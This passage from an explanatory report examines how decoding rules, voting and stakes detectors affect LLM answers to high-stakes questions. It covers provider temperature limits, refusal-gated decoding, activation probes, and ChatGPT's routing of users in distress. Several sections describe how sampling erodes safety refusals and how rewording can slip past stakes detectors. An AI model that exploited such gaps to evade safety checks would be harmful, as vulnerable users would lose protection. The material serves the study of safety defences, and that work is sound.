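| Share of samples that are wrong | One sample per person | A vote of 11 per person | The most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80,000 | about 85 | 0 |
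| 60% | 600,000 | about 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

When 8% of samples are wrong, a fixed answer is clearly better if it is the most common one. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee that for longer answers, as the earlier brain bleed example showed. An operator who drew one sample and stored it for everyone would have an 8% chance of misleading all million people and a 92% chance of misleading none, so the expected number misled would still be 80,000.

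A mistake that the model makes every time is easier to find and correct than one it makes occasionally. A tester will see it in a single answer, but would need 36 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that appears in 8% of answers. The operator can also reproduce the consistent mistake, check that a repair works, and warn everyone who asked the question. If sampling produced the mistake in 8% of a million conversations, the operator would have to search all of them to find the 80,000 affected.

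Users, however, lose a way to notice the mistake. When answers are sampled, someone who got the wrong one and compares it with another person's will see a difference 92% of the time. If the answer is fixed, the two will always match, and both people may take this as confirmation of the wrong dose. They then learn of the mistake only through something else, such as a pharmacist, a package leaflet or an injury. A fixed answer therefore makes most sense when the operator checks it.

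Real systems fall between these extremes. People word the same question in different ways, and even answers from greedy decoding can change between runs, as Larsen's tests showed.

### Can randomness be fairer?

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) give a moral argument for randomness in hiring and lending. Suppose an employer's screening program rejects a qualified applicant because of a chance pattern in its training data. They argue that this alone does not wrong the applicant, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own aims efficiently. The moral problem arises when many employers use the same program, or programs trained on the same data. An arbitrary rule then shuts the same person out of a whole field of work, without the justification that exclusion on that scale requires.

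Their remedy is to keep several programs of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose two programs each find nine of the ten qualified applicants, but one misses Alice and the other misses Juan. If five employers all use the second program, all five reject Juan. If each employer picks between the programs at random, all five reject him only about 3% of the time, and the programs make no more mistakes than before.

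Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the argument to scarce goods such as kidneys. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that everyone with a claim to such a good should get a chance at it, with better odds for stronger claims. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving after a transplant and another has a 49% chance, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's nearly equal claim. The estimates may also be too uncertain to rank the two patients.

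Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a lottery could give a medicine to someone who would lose a finger without it rather than to someone who would die. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues propose serving the strongest claims first and holding a lottery among those near the cutoff.

Using a lottery can reduce accuracy only slightly. Jain and colleagues used Swiss unemployment records to simulate giving help to the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for a year. With one type of model, 64.3% of those selected stayed out of work that long. When a lottery assigned about a third of the places, the figure was 64.1%. Each person's weight in the lottery was the share of 11 retrained models that would have selected them. Someone selected by four of the 11 therefore still had a chance of getting help, which they would not have had under a majority vote.

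One reply is that a fair system treats like cases alike, so two people with the same symptoms should get the same advice. Creel and Hellman distinguish two meanings of this principle. It may require the same rule for everyone, which a lottery that covers everyone satisfies. Or it may require the same result for people who are alike in the ways that matter to the decision. In their view, a rule that gives such people different results serves its purpose less well but wrongs no one.

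Their answer is plausible for a lender but much less so for medical advice. A lender may pursue its own profit, but people who ask about a drug dose are relying on the answer to serve their interests. Creel and Hellman make an exception for settings such as criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty of accuracy. Jain and colleagues also exclude criminal justice, because defendants aren't competing with each other and each case needs its own judgment. Most requests for advice also involve no competition and need individual judgment.

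Advice also doesn't need to be rationed by lottery, because one person can learn the right dose without depriving anyone else of it. Choosing randomly between equally accurate hiring programs doesn't reduce accuracy, but sampling in the 8% example misleads 80,000 people and benefits no one.

The case for randomness is stronger when advice steers people toward something scarce, such as a clinic with few appointments. The worry about repeated exclusion also applies to advice. Someone with an unusual condition might consult a hospital's assistant, an insurer's app and a general chatbot, all built on one model, and get the same wrong answer three times. Sampling won't help if the error is consistent, but using different models might, to the extent that they don't share it.

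### How much variety is there to lose?

Decoding can remove only the variety that sampling produces, and there may not be much of it. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from each of 25 models, at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. They used a neural network to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of pairings of a model and a question, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

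Changing the sampling settings made little difference. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and added min-p, which excludes tokens that are much less probable than the most likely one. About 61% of pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. The original study used answers to different questions as its baseline, and these have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

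It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

They also asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Voting would return the river every time and discard rarer metaphors, such as glaciers and pickpockets, but most single samples would have mentioned the river anyway. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compared models' emotional norms with people's, found that changing the temperature also made minimal practical difference to the models' numerical ratings, because most clustered around the same values.

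The wording of the prompt can affect the variety of answers more than the temperature does. On 12 topics, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

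Much of the variety in the time metaphors came from the 132 answers, out of 750, that offered several at once. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in those answers. The same may not be true of medical questions, but for the man with chest pain, asking the model to list the causes a doctor should rule out seems a better way to get it to mention the aorta than raising the temperature.

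## What can a deployed system still switch, and who already switches by stakes?

Developers who build on the newest commercial models can mostly no longer change the temperature or top-p. They can still pay for more reasoning, ask the model several times and vote on the answers, or pass a question to a person. Some research systems change the decoding rule from one prompt or token to the next, but they base the change on likely refusals or the kind of task, not on the harm a wrong answer could do. When ChatGPT detects signs of serious distress, it switches to another model rather than to another decoding rule.

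### The disappearing temperature setting

These are the limits that three major providers place on developers:

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Control over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Any non-default value returns an error | Five effort levels; developers can turn reasoning off at the lowest three |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Developers have to leave them out | Five effort levels; reasoning always on |
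| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available | Effort levels from "low" upward |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available only at effort "none" | Effort levels that include "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Any value has no effect | Thinking levels |

Anthropic also returns the error on Claude Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* states that, on Amazon's hosting service, the model's temperature must be 1.0 or unset and its top-p must be 0.99 or unset. For the current version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit both.

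OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from every request that uses reasoning. Log-probabilities give the probability of each token in the answer, so removing them also removes one of the three kinds of confidence described earlier. GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow reasoning to be set to "none", so these restrictions always apply. TrustList's software directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the version released in November 2026 also rejects "none". If OpenAI has kept the GPT-6 rule, its newest Astra has no adjustable temperature either.

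Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* only advised developers to keep the default temperature, since low values can cause looping. With Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google began to ignore developers' sampling settings, and it says that later generations will return an error if developers set them.

An ignored setting is riskier than an error, because an error would alert developers on the first day. Suppose a hospital runs its assistant on an older Gemini model at temperature 0, then switches to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The software keeps working and its configuration still shows 0, but the model now samples at the default, which Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists as temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.

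Intermediaries can also hide the change. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature and top-p for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A developer who relies on a low temperature should send the same prompt many times and check how much the answers vary.

The restrictions also limit what outsiders can find out. Larsen could compare four temperatures because the models were open, but nobody outside the three companies can run the same experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

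### What application builders can still do

*Reasoning effort* is the main control that remains. It affects how long the model reasons before it answers, so it isn't a decoding rule. On high-stakes questions, more effort might correct some consistent errors, because further reasoning could lead the model to an answer it would otherwise never have reached. Temperature only moves probability among answers the model already gives.

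An application can also raise the effort for a single message. OpenAI lets developers change the effort partway through a conversation, and Anthropic offers a similar feature in beta. A chatbot could answer a question about dinner at low effort and the next question, about mixing two drugs, at high effort. This is probably the closest a developer can get to switching by stakes with one request to one of these models.

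Anthropic warns that the "max" effort level can bring diminishing returns and lead to overthinking on simpler tasks. It also changed the amount of reasoning behind each level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and the default is "medium" on Opus 5.5 but "high" on Fable 5.2. If an application doesn't set the level, switching models will therefore change how much reasoning goes into every medical answer, without raising an error. Developers would have to measure how often each level produces harmful answers to their own questions.

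Google suggests *instructions* in place of a low temperature, advising developers who want more deterministic output to write explicit rules for their use case. The model still samples, but rules can correct errors that a lower temperature can't. If a model tells every user with a sudden severe headache to rest, lowering the temperature leaves the error in place, while a rule to send such users to an emergency department might remove it. However, developers have to anticipate such a case to write a rule for it.

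*Repeated calls* still allow majority voting and MBR decoding, because both work on finished text. The developer's software collects several answers, then counts or compares them or has another model judge them. Gemini 3 models no longer accept a request for several candidates at once, so the software must send the prompt once per answer. The fixed temperature does little harm here, because voting needs samples that vary. It also prevents developers from making agreement look stronger by turning the temperature down, a mistake described earlier.

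When Mehta's Gemini 3 Pro runs came out nearly identical, setting top-p explicitly restored the variation, but that setting would have no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Cost is a good reason to save repeated calls for serious questions. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If the reasoning and the answer together take 2,000 tokens, one answer costs 8 cents and ten cost 80 cents. Over a million messages, drawing ten answers instead of one adds $720,000, or $14,400 if the application does it only for the 2% of messages that look serious. These figures exclude the cost of input tokens and of a judge model.

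*Abstention* needs no access to the model's settings, and neither does storing an answer that an expert has checked.

### What requires control of the model

Greedy decoding, low temperatures and custom rules for choosing tokens are now mostly available only to providers and people who run open-weight models on their own machines. The same is true of consensus sampling, Tan and colleagues' classifiers and Daheim and colleagues' version of MBR, which need the model's probabilities, internal activity or weights.

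A provider can also change its decoding without telling anyone. If a company lowered the temperature for medical questions, users couldn't tell from a single reply, because sampling can produce the same text as greedy decoding. Developers could find out by sending the same prompts many times, but only if the change applied to the developer interface as well as the consumer app.

A hospital that wants to choose its decoding rule therefore needs an open model, which may be weaker than the best commercial one. The relevant comparison is how much harm each complete system does, since a stronger model at a fixed temperature may well give fewer harmful answers than a weaker model at its ideal temperature.

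### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues' method is a working example of a decoding rule that changes with the request. It is meant to let a model write varied text at a high temperature without losing the refusals it would give under greedy decoding. The method starts each answer with greedy decoding. If the opening resembles a known refusal, it finishes that answer; otherwise, it discards the text and samples a new one.

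After each of the first three tokens, the system checks whether the greedy answer could still match a known refusal. An answer that starts with "I" continues because it could become "I'm sorry", but one that starts with "To" stops because no known refusal starts that way. The model processes the prompt only once and reuses the stored result for the sampled answer.

The list of refusal openings combines a standard set, a few the researchers wrote, and 2 to 20 they learned for each model. They kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

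The method adds little delay because most answers can be identified almost immediately. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method discarded an average of 1.05 to 1.37 tokens on requests that the model answered. Across the seven models, the typical delay grew by 2% to 4%, whereas generating a full greedy answer first would nearly double the delay.

At temperature 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the greedy refusals on average, and refusal-gated decoding kept 98.3%. The difference is larger for someone who asks repeatedly. The next table covers the requests that each model refuses under greedy decoding and gives the share for which at least one of ten answers was not a refusal:

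| Model | Sampling, T = 1 | Gated, T = 1 | Sampling, T = 2 | Gated, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 9.6% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 6.1% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The temperature 1 columns matter more in practice, and they show a real benefit at an ordinary setting. However, the figures count lost refusals rather than harmful answers, and some of the refused requests were harmless, so losing the refusal was sometimes an improvement.

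Most of the remaining failures come from refusals with unusual wording. For Qwen2.5, the list missed about 20% of greedy refusals, but the sampled answer was usually a refusal too. For Llama, the list missed only 2.5%, but about 40% of the samples that followed were not refusals.

#### What triggers the switch

Howard and colleagues also tested classifiers that judge the request instead of the start of the answer and send harmful-looking prompts to greedy decoding. Two of them preserved about as many refusals as the gated method. But on JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics, these two also triggered greedy decoding for 40% to 77% of the requests that the model would have answered, compared with less than 2% for the gated method.

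Those users would still have received answers, but less varied ones. Even so, a detector that reacts to a topic can switch far more often than necessary, and a detector of high-stakes questions could too.

A second version of the method often skips the greedy text. It uses the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. With this activity, a simple classifier could almost perfectly separate requests the model would refuse from those it would answer, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 for all seven models. The added delay fell to 0.5% or less.

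#### What the gate leaves unchanged

Refusal-gated decoding can make refusals more common but not less common, which gives it an advantage over simply switching to temperature 0. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 60% of samples and its greedy answer is a refusal. Sampling complies 40% of the time, while greedy and gated decoding never comply, provided the list recognizes the refusal. If the model instead refuses in 40% of samples and its greedy answer complies, greedy decoding always complies, while gated decoding complies 60% of the time, as sampling does.

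The method adds no protection when the greedy answer is harmful or when the user asks for ordinary advice. The model answers a question about a child's dose of painkiller rather than refusing, so the system discards the greedy opening and samples the dose at the high temperature. Among requests with a harmless greedy answer, 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model, and the gate lets these answers through.

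### Temperature that adapts to the token or the task

Some decoding rules adjust at every token. *Min-p* excludes tokens whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. If the fraction is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 when the top token has probability 0.9, and 0.02 when it has probability 0.2. Sampling is therefore close to greedy decoding when one token dominates and more varied when many are plausible.

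Howard and colleagues had to use a related rule, p-less sampling, to test Llama. With Llama's usual top-p of 0.9, their detector classed 99.97% of the model's answers at temperature 2 as broken text.

These rules respond to the model's uncertainty but not to the stakes, which can be a mistake for a drug dose. If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.5 and "50" a probability of 0.4, min-p keeps both and the system picks one at random. That variety is useful in a story, but a system writing a dosing instruction should ask for help when it is this uncertain.

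Dhuliawala and colleagues added a small network that reads a language model's internal state and picks a temperature from a short list. To train the network, they have the language model answer each prompt several times at different temperatures and score the answers with a reward model. The network then learns to pick the temperatures that produced the best answers more often and those that produced the worst less often. The language model's own weights don't change.

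The network learned to use low temperatures for math problems and higher ones for stories. When every sentence of a story had to begin with certain letters, it lowered the temperature at the start of each sentence and raised it afterward. A single answer can therefore use low temperatures in some places and higher ones in others, which would suit advice that needs an exact dose and a kind explanation.

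This design doesn't account for harm, but a developer could change that by using a reward model that heavily penalizes dangerous answers. The network might then learn to lower the temperature for questions about doses. But on questions where the greedy answer is wrong and some samples are right, higher temperatures would score better, so the network would learn to raise the temperature if it could recognize such questions.

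### ChatGPT's switch for people in distress

No major provider appears to have announced that it changes its decoding rule for high-stakes questions, but OpenAI has announced a similar switch between models. On September 2, 2025, a week after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, it said ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

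Later that month, users noticed that some replies came from a model they hadn't chosen. Many of those who complained were paying subscribers who preferred GPT-4o for its warmer style. They objected that ChatGPT switched models without notice, and some reported that emotional but harmless messages had triggered the switch.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained on social media that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system. The system routed each message separately, so a conversation could switch to another model for one reply and switch back for the next. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

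On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had just updated to better recognize and support people in distress. About a month earlier, it had promised slower, more careful reasoning for these conversations. The change makes sense because a person in crisis may not wait for a long chain of thought.

Later in October, OpenAI reported that its work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That reduction reflects better training more than routing, so it doesn't show how much routing helped. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, ending the choice that many of the complaints were about.

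Anthropic offers developers another kind of switch, now in beta, for requests that the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 decline. The developer receives the category of the declined request, such as "bio", and Anthropic can rerun the request on a model it recommends for that category. The permitted substitutes are two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which don't receive the first model's reasoning. Developers turn this feature on themselves and can see why a switch happened, while ChatGPT's users had to work that out for themselves.

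Both companies change the model, so their experience applies to changing the decoding rule only by analogy. It shows that a company can classify and redirect individual messages in a very large product, and that some users resent being redirected without being told. It doesn't show that lower temperatures or voting would make the redirected answers safer, because a second model can avoid an error that the first makes consistently, but a new decoding rule can't.

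The complaints might not carry over either. GPT-4o's users recognized the switch by a change in tone, which a lower temperature would rarely cause. Switching the decoding rule would therefore annoy fewer people, but they would also find it harder to notice when the switch went wrong.

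## How would switching by detected stakes fail?

A system that changes its decoding rule for serious questions needs a *stakes detector*, a classifier that estimates whether a wrong answer to a message could cause serious harm. Current detectors miss many serious messages, and because such messages are rare, most of the messages they flag may not be serious. Even perfect detection would not help if the *careful rule*, the decoding rule used for serious questions, gave no safer answers than the usual rule.

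### What detectors catch

McKenzie and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, on the numbers that Llama 3.3 70B computes internally as it reads a message. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe needs only about a millionth of the computation of a separate language-model classifier with similar accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the roughly 8,000 training messages. The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, posts about mental health and requests to use software tools.

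The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, so a serious message scored higher than an ordinary one more than nine times in ten. But a deployed detector needs a cutoff. With the cutoff set so that 1% of ordinary messages caused a false alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the serious messages, and the best language-model classifier caught only 55%.

Real messages would probably be harder to classify. GPT-4o also labeled the test data by rating each message's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed every message rated 4 to 7, the cases a detector is most likely to get wrong. In *MHDash* (2026), which tested older models on mental health dialogues, mid-severity risk was harder to identify than extreme risk and caused most of the misses. But adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where a probe would run significantly improved the probe.

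Experts don't fully agree on the stakes either. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated the severity of risk in the same mental health conversations. Pairs of clinicians agreed 75% of the time overall and 66% of the time on suicide risk. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 50 clinicians sorted psychiatric cases into four levels of urgency, and pairs agreed 63% of the time. Borderline messages may therefore have no agreed right label to train on, so a developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

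### Rare messages and false alarms

McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were half serious and half ordinary messages, but serious messages are much rarer in real traffic. If 1% of 100,000 messages were serious, the best probe would catch 430 of them and miss 570. It would also flag 990 of the 99,000 ordinary messages, so fewer than a third of the messages it flagged would be serious.

Some dangers are much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector for suicide risk had the same accuracy as the best probe, these would be the results:

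| Per 100,000 messages | 1% are serious | 0.05% are serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious messages | 1,000 | 50 |
| Caught | 430 | about 22 |
| Missed | 570 | about 28 |
| False alarms | 990 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 30% | 2% |

OpenAI compares detecting such rare conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warns that its estimates could change significantly because these conversations are hard to detect and count. Questions about drug doses, leases and investments would add to the total, so the share of all serious messages must be higher than 0.05%, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

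Lowering the cutoff catches more of the serious messages but also causes more false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues consider false-alarm rates of 20% to 40% reasonable if an alarm only triggers a further check. In the 1% example, those rates would mean rechecking 19,800 to 39,600 ordinary messages. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm does, since an unnecessary vote among ten answers wastes some computation, while an unnecessary referral to a person wastes someone's time.

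### Newer detectors

A two-stage detector reduces the computation needed for further checks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that Google DeepMind built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and passes the uncertain cases to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. The method should also work for detecting high stakes, though that is a different target from misuse.

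The best evidence from real use comes from Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. A fast classifier flags messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks them. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and switches Ash into a "risk mitigation mode" for up to five turns, with closer monitoring of its replies.

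*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 Ash conversations. A language-model judge read each conversation four times and flagged 800 for review. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of these, and clinicians found 80 genuine cases among the rest. The classifier had therefore caught at most 85% of the genuine cases among the flagged conversations.

In 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed, Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources anyway. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, and the users had all agreed to share their data, so the sample may be unusual. Still, the result is a strong argument for building careful behavior into every reply rather than relying on the switch alone.

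The audit also shows the effect of rarity. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The judge flagged all six and had a false-alarm rate below 1%, yet 5 of its 11 flags were wrong. The judge did much better than McKenzie and colleagues' 43%, partly because suicide and self-harm are a narrower target than "high stakes" and because it could read the whole finished conversation. With only six cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 54%.

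### When is a detector worth having?

Let B be the average harm that the careful rule avoids on a serious message, after subtracting its own cost there. Let C be what it costs on an ordinary message in lost variety, delay and computation. Let q be the share of messages that are serious, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. If the detector itself costs almost nothing, as a probe does, the average benefit per message is

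$$\text{switching: } qtB - (1-q)fC \qquad\qquad \text{careful rule everywhere: } qB - (1-q)C$$

Switching is better than never using the careful rule when

$$\frac{C}{B} < \frac{qt}{(1-q)f}$$

and better than using it on every message when

$$\frac{C}{B} > \frac{q(1-t)}{(1-q)(1-f)}$$

With the best probe's figures, t = 0.43 and f = 0.01, the rule gives these choices:

| Share of serious messages | Use the careful rule everywhere if C is | Use a detector if C is | Never use the careful rule if C is |
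|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | below 0.03% of B | 0.03% to 2% of B | above 2% of B |
| 1% | below 0.6% of B | 0.6% to 43% of B | above 43% of B |
| 30% | below 25% of B | 25% of B to 18 times B | above 18 times B |

When C is close to zero, the careful rule should run everywhere. A detector would save almost nothing on ordinary messages and would leave some serious ones unprotected. A lower temperature is the obvious candidate where the provider still allows it, because it needs no extra computation and does little harm in a product where variety doesn't matter. A detector makes more sense for rules that need much more computation, such as voting.

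Suppose a vote among ten answers cuts the rate of harmful answers to serious questions from 5% to 3%, and each answer costs 8 cents, as in the earlier example. In 100,000 messages, of which 1% are serious, the best probe triggers 1,420 votes, which add about $1,000 in cost and prevent about 9 harmful answers. Voting on every message adds $72,000 and prevents 20. Preventing the additional 11 or so costs about $6,200 each, a low price for avoiding a death but a high one for avoiding a wasted trip to a pharmacy.

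This assumes that B is positive, which nobody has measured for many careful rules. Vowels and colleagues compared 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated mental health cases, and found that higher reasoning settings didn't improve how the models handled risk on average, though the best models already scored close to the maximum and had little room to improve. If B is zero, it is best to keep the same rule, and if B is negative, a better detector does more harm. A developer who plans to raise the reasoning effort for people in distress should therefore first check that it helps.

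### One rule for a whole product

A developer can do without a detector by choosing one decoding rule for each product. In a triage tool, which tells people how urgently they need care, perhaps 30% of messages are serious. According to the table, the careful rule should run on every message there unless the loss on an ordinary message is more than a quarter of B. A single rule is also easier to test, and no answer depends on whether a classifier labeled the message correctly. The same company could still use a rule that produces more varied text in its writing assistant.

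This works less well for a general chatbot, where one person may ask for a poem, a recipe and a drug dose in the same hour. It also still requires some detection. For example, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for health questions, still has to detect when to show a banner with a crisis line.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that the banner appeared erratically. One test case was a man who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. Ten of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts never triggered it. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for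 patients who had one.

### Seven ways a switch could go wrong

No one appears to have published a test of a chatbot that changes its decoding rule according to the stakes, so each of these failures is at least partly an inference from related evidence:

| Failure | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent errors reach the most serious questions | Chatbots make the same triage error again and again | The careful rule makes such errors more frequent |
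| The stakes emerge late | Models and some detectors do worse in long conversations | The switch comes after the damage |
| Answers conflict across the switch | No direct evidence | The user misreads the reason for the change |
| Detection is uneven | A detector missed one user's private code | Some languages and dialects get less protection |
| Users reword their messages | Single words change a detector's result | Users learn to avoid or trigger the switch |
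| Tests use a different rule | Changing the answer format changes the results | Published scores overstate the safety of a switching system |
| The careful answer is slow | Reasoning classifiers are too slow for live use | The delay harms someone in an emergency |

#### Consistent errors on the most serious questions

When a model often gives the same wrong answer to a question, voting or greedy decoding can make it give that answer nearly every time. A stakes detector would use these methods on the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

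ChatGPT Health's answers about a severe asthma attack show how this could happen. Ramaswamy and colleagues presented the attack in 32 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether test results were included. The patient needed to go to an emergency department, but in 28 of them ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. If repeated samples were wrong at the same rate, a single answer would send the patient to the emergency department one time in eight, and a majority vote of 11 samples would about one time in a thousand.

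The chatbot's stated confidence probably wouldn't expose such an error. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots psychiatric emergencies in 415 trials. In 23 trials, the chatbots recommended care that was too slow, and they reported high confidence every time. Confidence was high in 96% of all trials with a rating, so it contained almost no information. However, when the chatbots got the urgency wrong, they erred toward too much care 97% of the time. For a model with that tendency, voting on emergencies would mostly reinforce the right answer.

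The remedy is to test the careful rule on serious questions with known answers before switching to it. Where the most common answer is wrong, flagged messages should instead be answered from a written rule or a reference text, or by a person.

#### Stakes that emerge late

A user may start by mentioning poor sleep and bring up suicidal thoughts ten messages later. A detector that reads only the first message will miss the change, and one trained on short texts may miss it even if it reads the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues observed the second problem when they moved from short inputs to long ones.

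One cause of failure is averaging a probe's scores over a long text. Suppose a probe gives a score of 10 to each of the 20 tokens in which a user discloses a danger, and −1 to every other token. In a 40-token message, the average is 4.5, which clearly triggers an alarm. In a 2,000-token conversation, the average is about −0.9, and the alarm is not triggered. Kramár and colleagues used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, which preserves the signal however long the text is, but a single misleading word can then trigger the alarm.

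The answers themselves also tend to get worse in longer conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer conversations. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 98.7% and 78%. The longer tests also judged more aspects of the response, so length may not explain the whole gap. Newer models seem to do better. OpenAI estimates that its models are over 95% reliable in long conversations, and the top models in tests by Vowels and colleagues, which ran for up to 20 turns, also scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk.

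One remedy is to check every message in the context of the whole conversation and keep the careful rule on once it has started, but false alarms then accumulate. If each message has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 18% of ordinary 20-message conversations will end up under the careful rule. Ash's five-turn limit is a compromise that limits how long a false alarm keeps the rule on, but a person who is still at risk on the sixth turn depends on the classifier to detect the danger again.

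#### Contradictory answers across a switch

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child, and the model gives the wrong dose in 30% of samples. The system first replies with an ordinary sample. The parent then mentions that the child is very sleepy, which triggers the detector, and the system answers the same question again with a vote of 11 samples. If the vote doesn't depend on the first reply, it will contradict that reply about 33% of the time.

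Two ordinary samples would conflict even more often, and after a switch the second answer is more likely to be right. But the parent will naturally conclude that the dose changed because the child is sleepy, and may then go back to the first dose when the child wakes up.

The opposite can happen if the model generates the samples for the vote with its first reply in context. Anthropic notes that a model treats the earlier part of a conversation as its own words and tends to stay consistent with it. All 11 samples may therefore repeat the wrong dose, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Anthropic tested something similar by having its models continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%.

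When the switch happens, the system should therefore answer the earlier question again without the first reply in its context. If the new answer differs, the system should tell the user plainly that the first one was wrong. No experiment appears to have tested this, with or without a change of decoding rule.

#### Uneven detection across languages and dialects

A detector learns to recognize danger from its training examples, so it may miss danger that people express in ways those examples don't include. McKenzie and colleagues' training data had 4,862 messages in English and a little over 1,000 each in Hindi, German and French. Accuracy on messages of the same kind didn't differ significantly between languages. But GPT-4o wrote all of the messages, and its Hindi may not resemble that of a frightened person typing on a phone. The tests didn't cover dialects separately.

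In one unusual case, a user set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for the level of risk. Ash's classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

The switch would be unfair as well as unreliable if the detector worked better in some languages than in others. If it caught 55% of serious messages in one language and 35% in another, 200 more of every 1,000 serious messages in the second language would get the ordinary rule. Developers can measure the detection rate separately for each language and, where the rate is low, add training examples or lower the cutoff. For languages with too few examples to measure, the careful rule could run on every message.

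#### Rewording to avoid or trigger the switch

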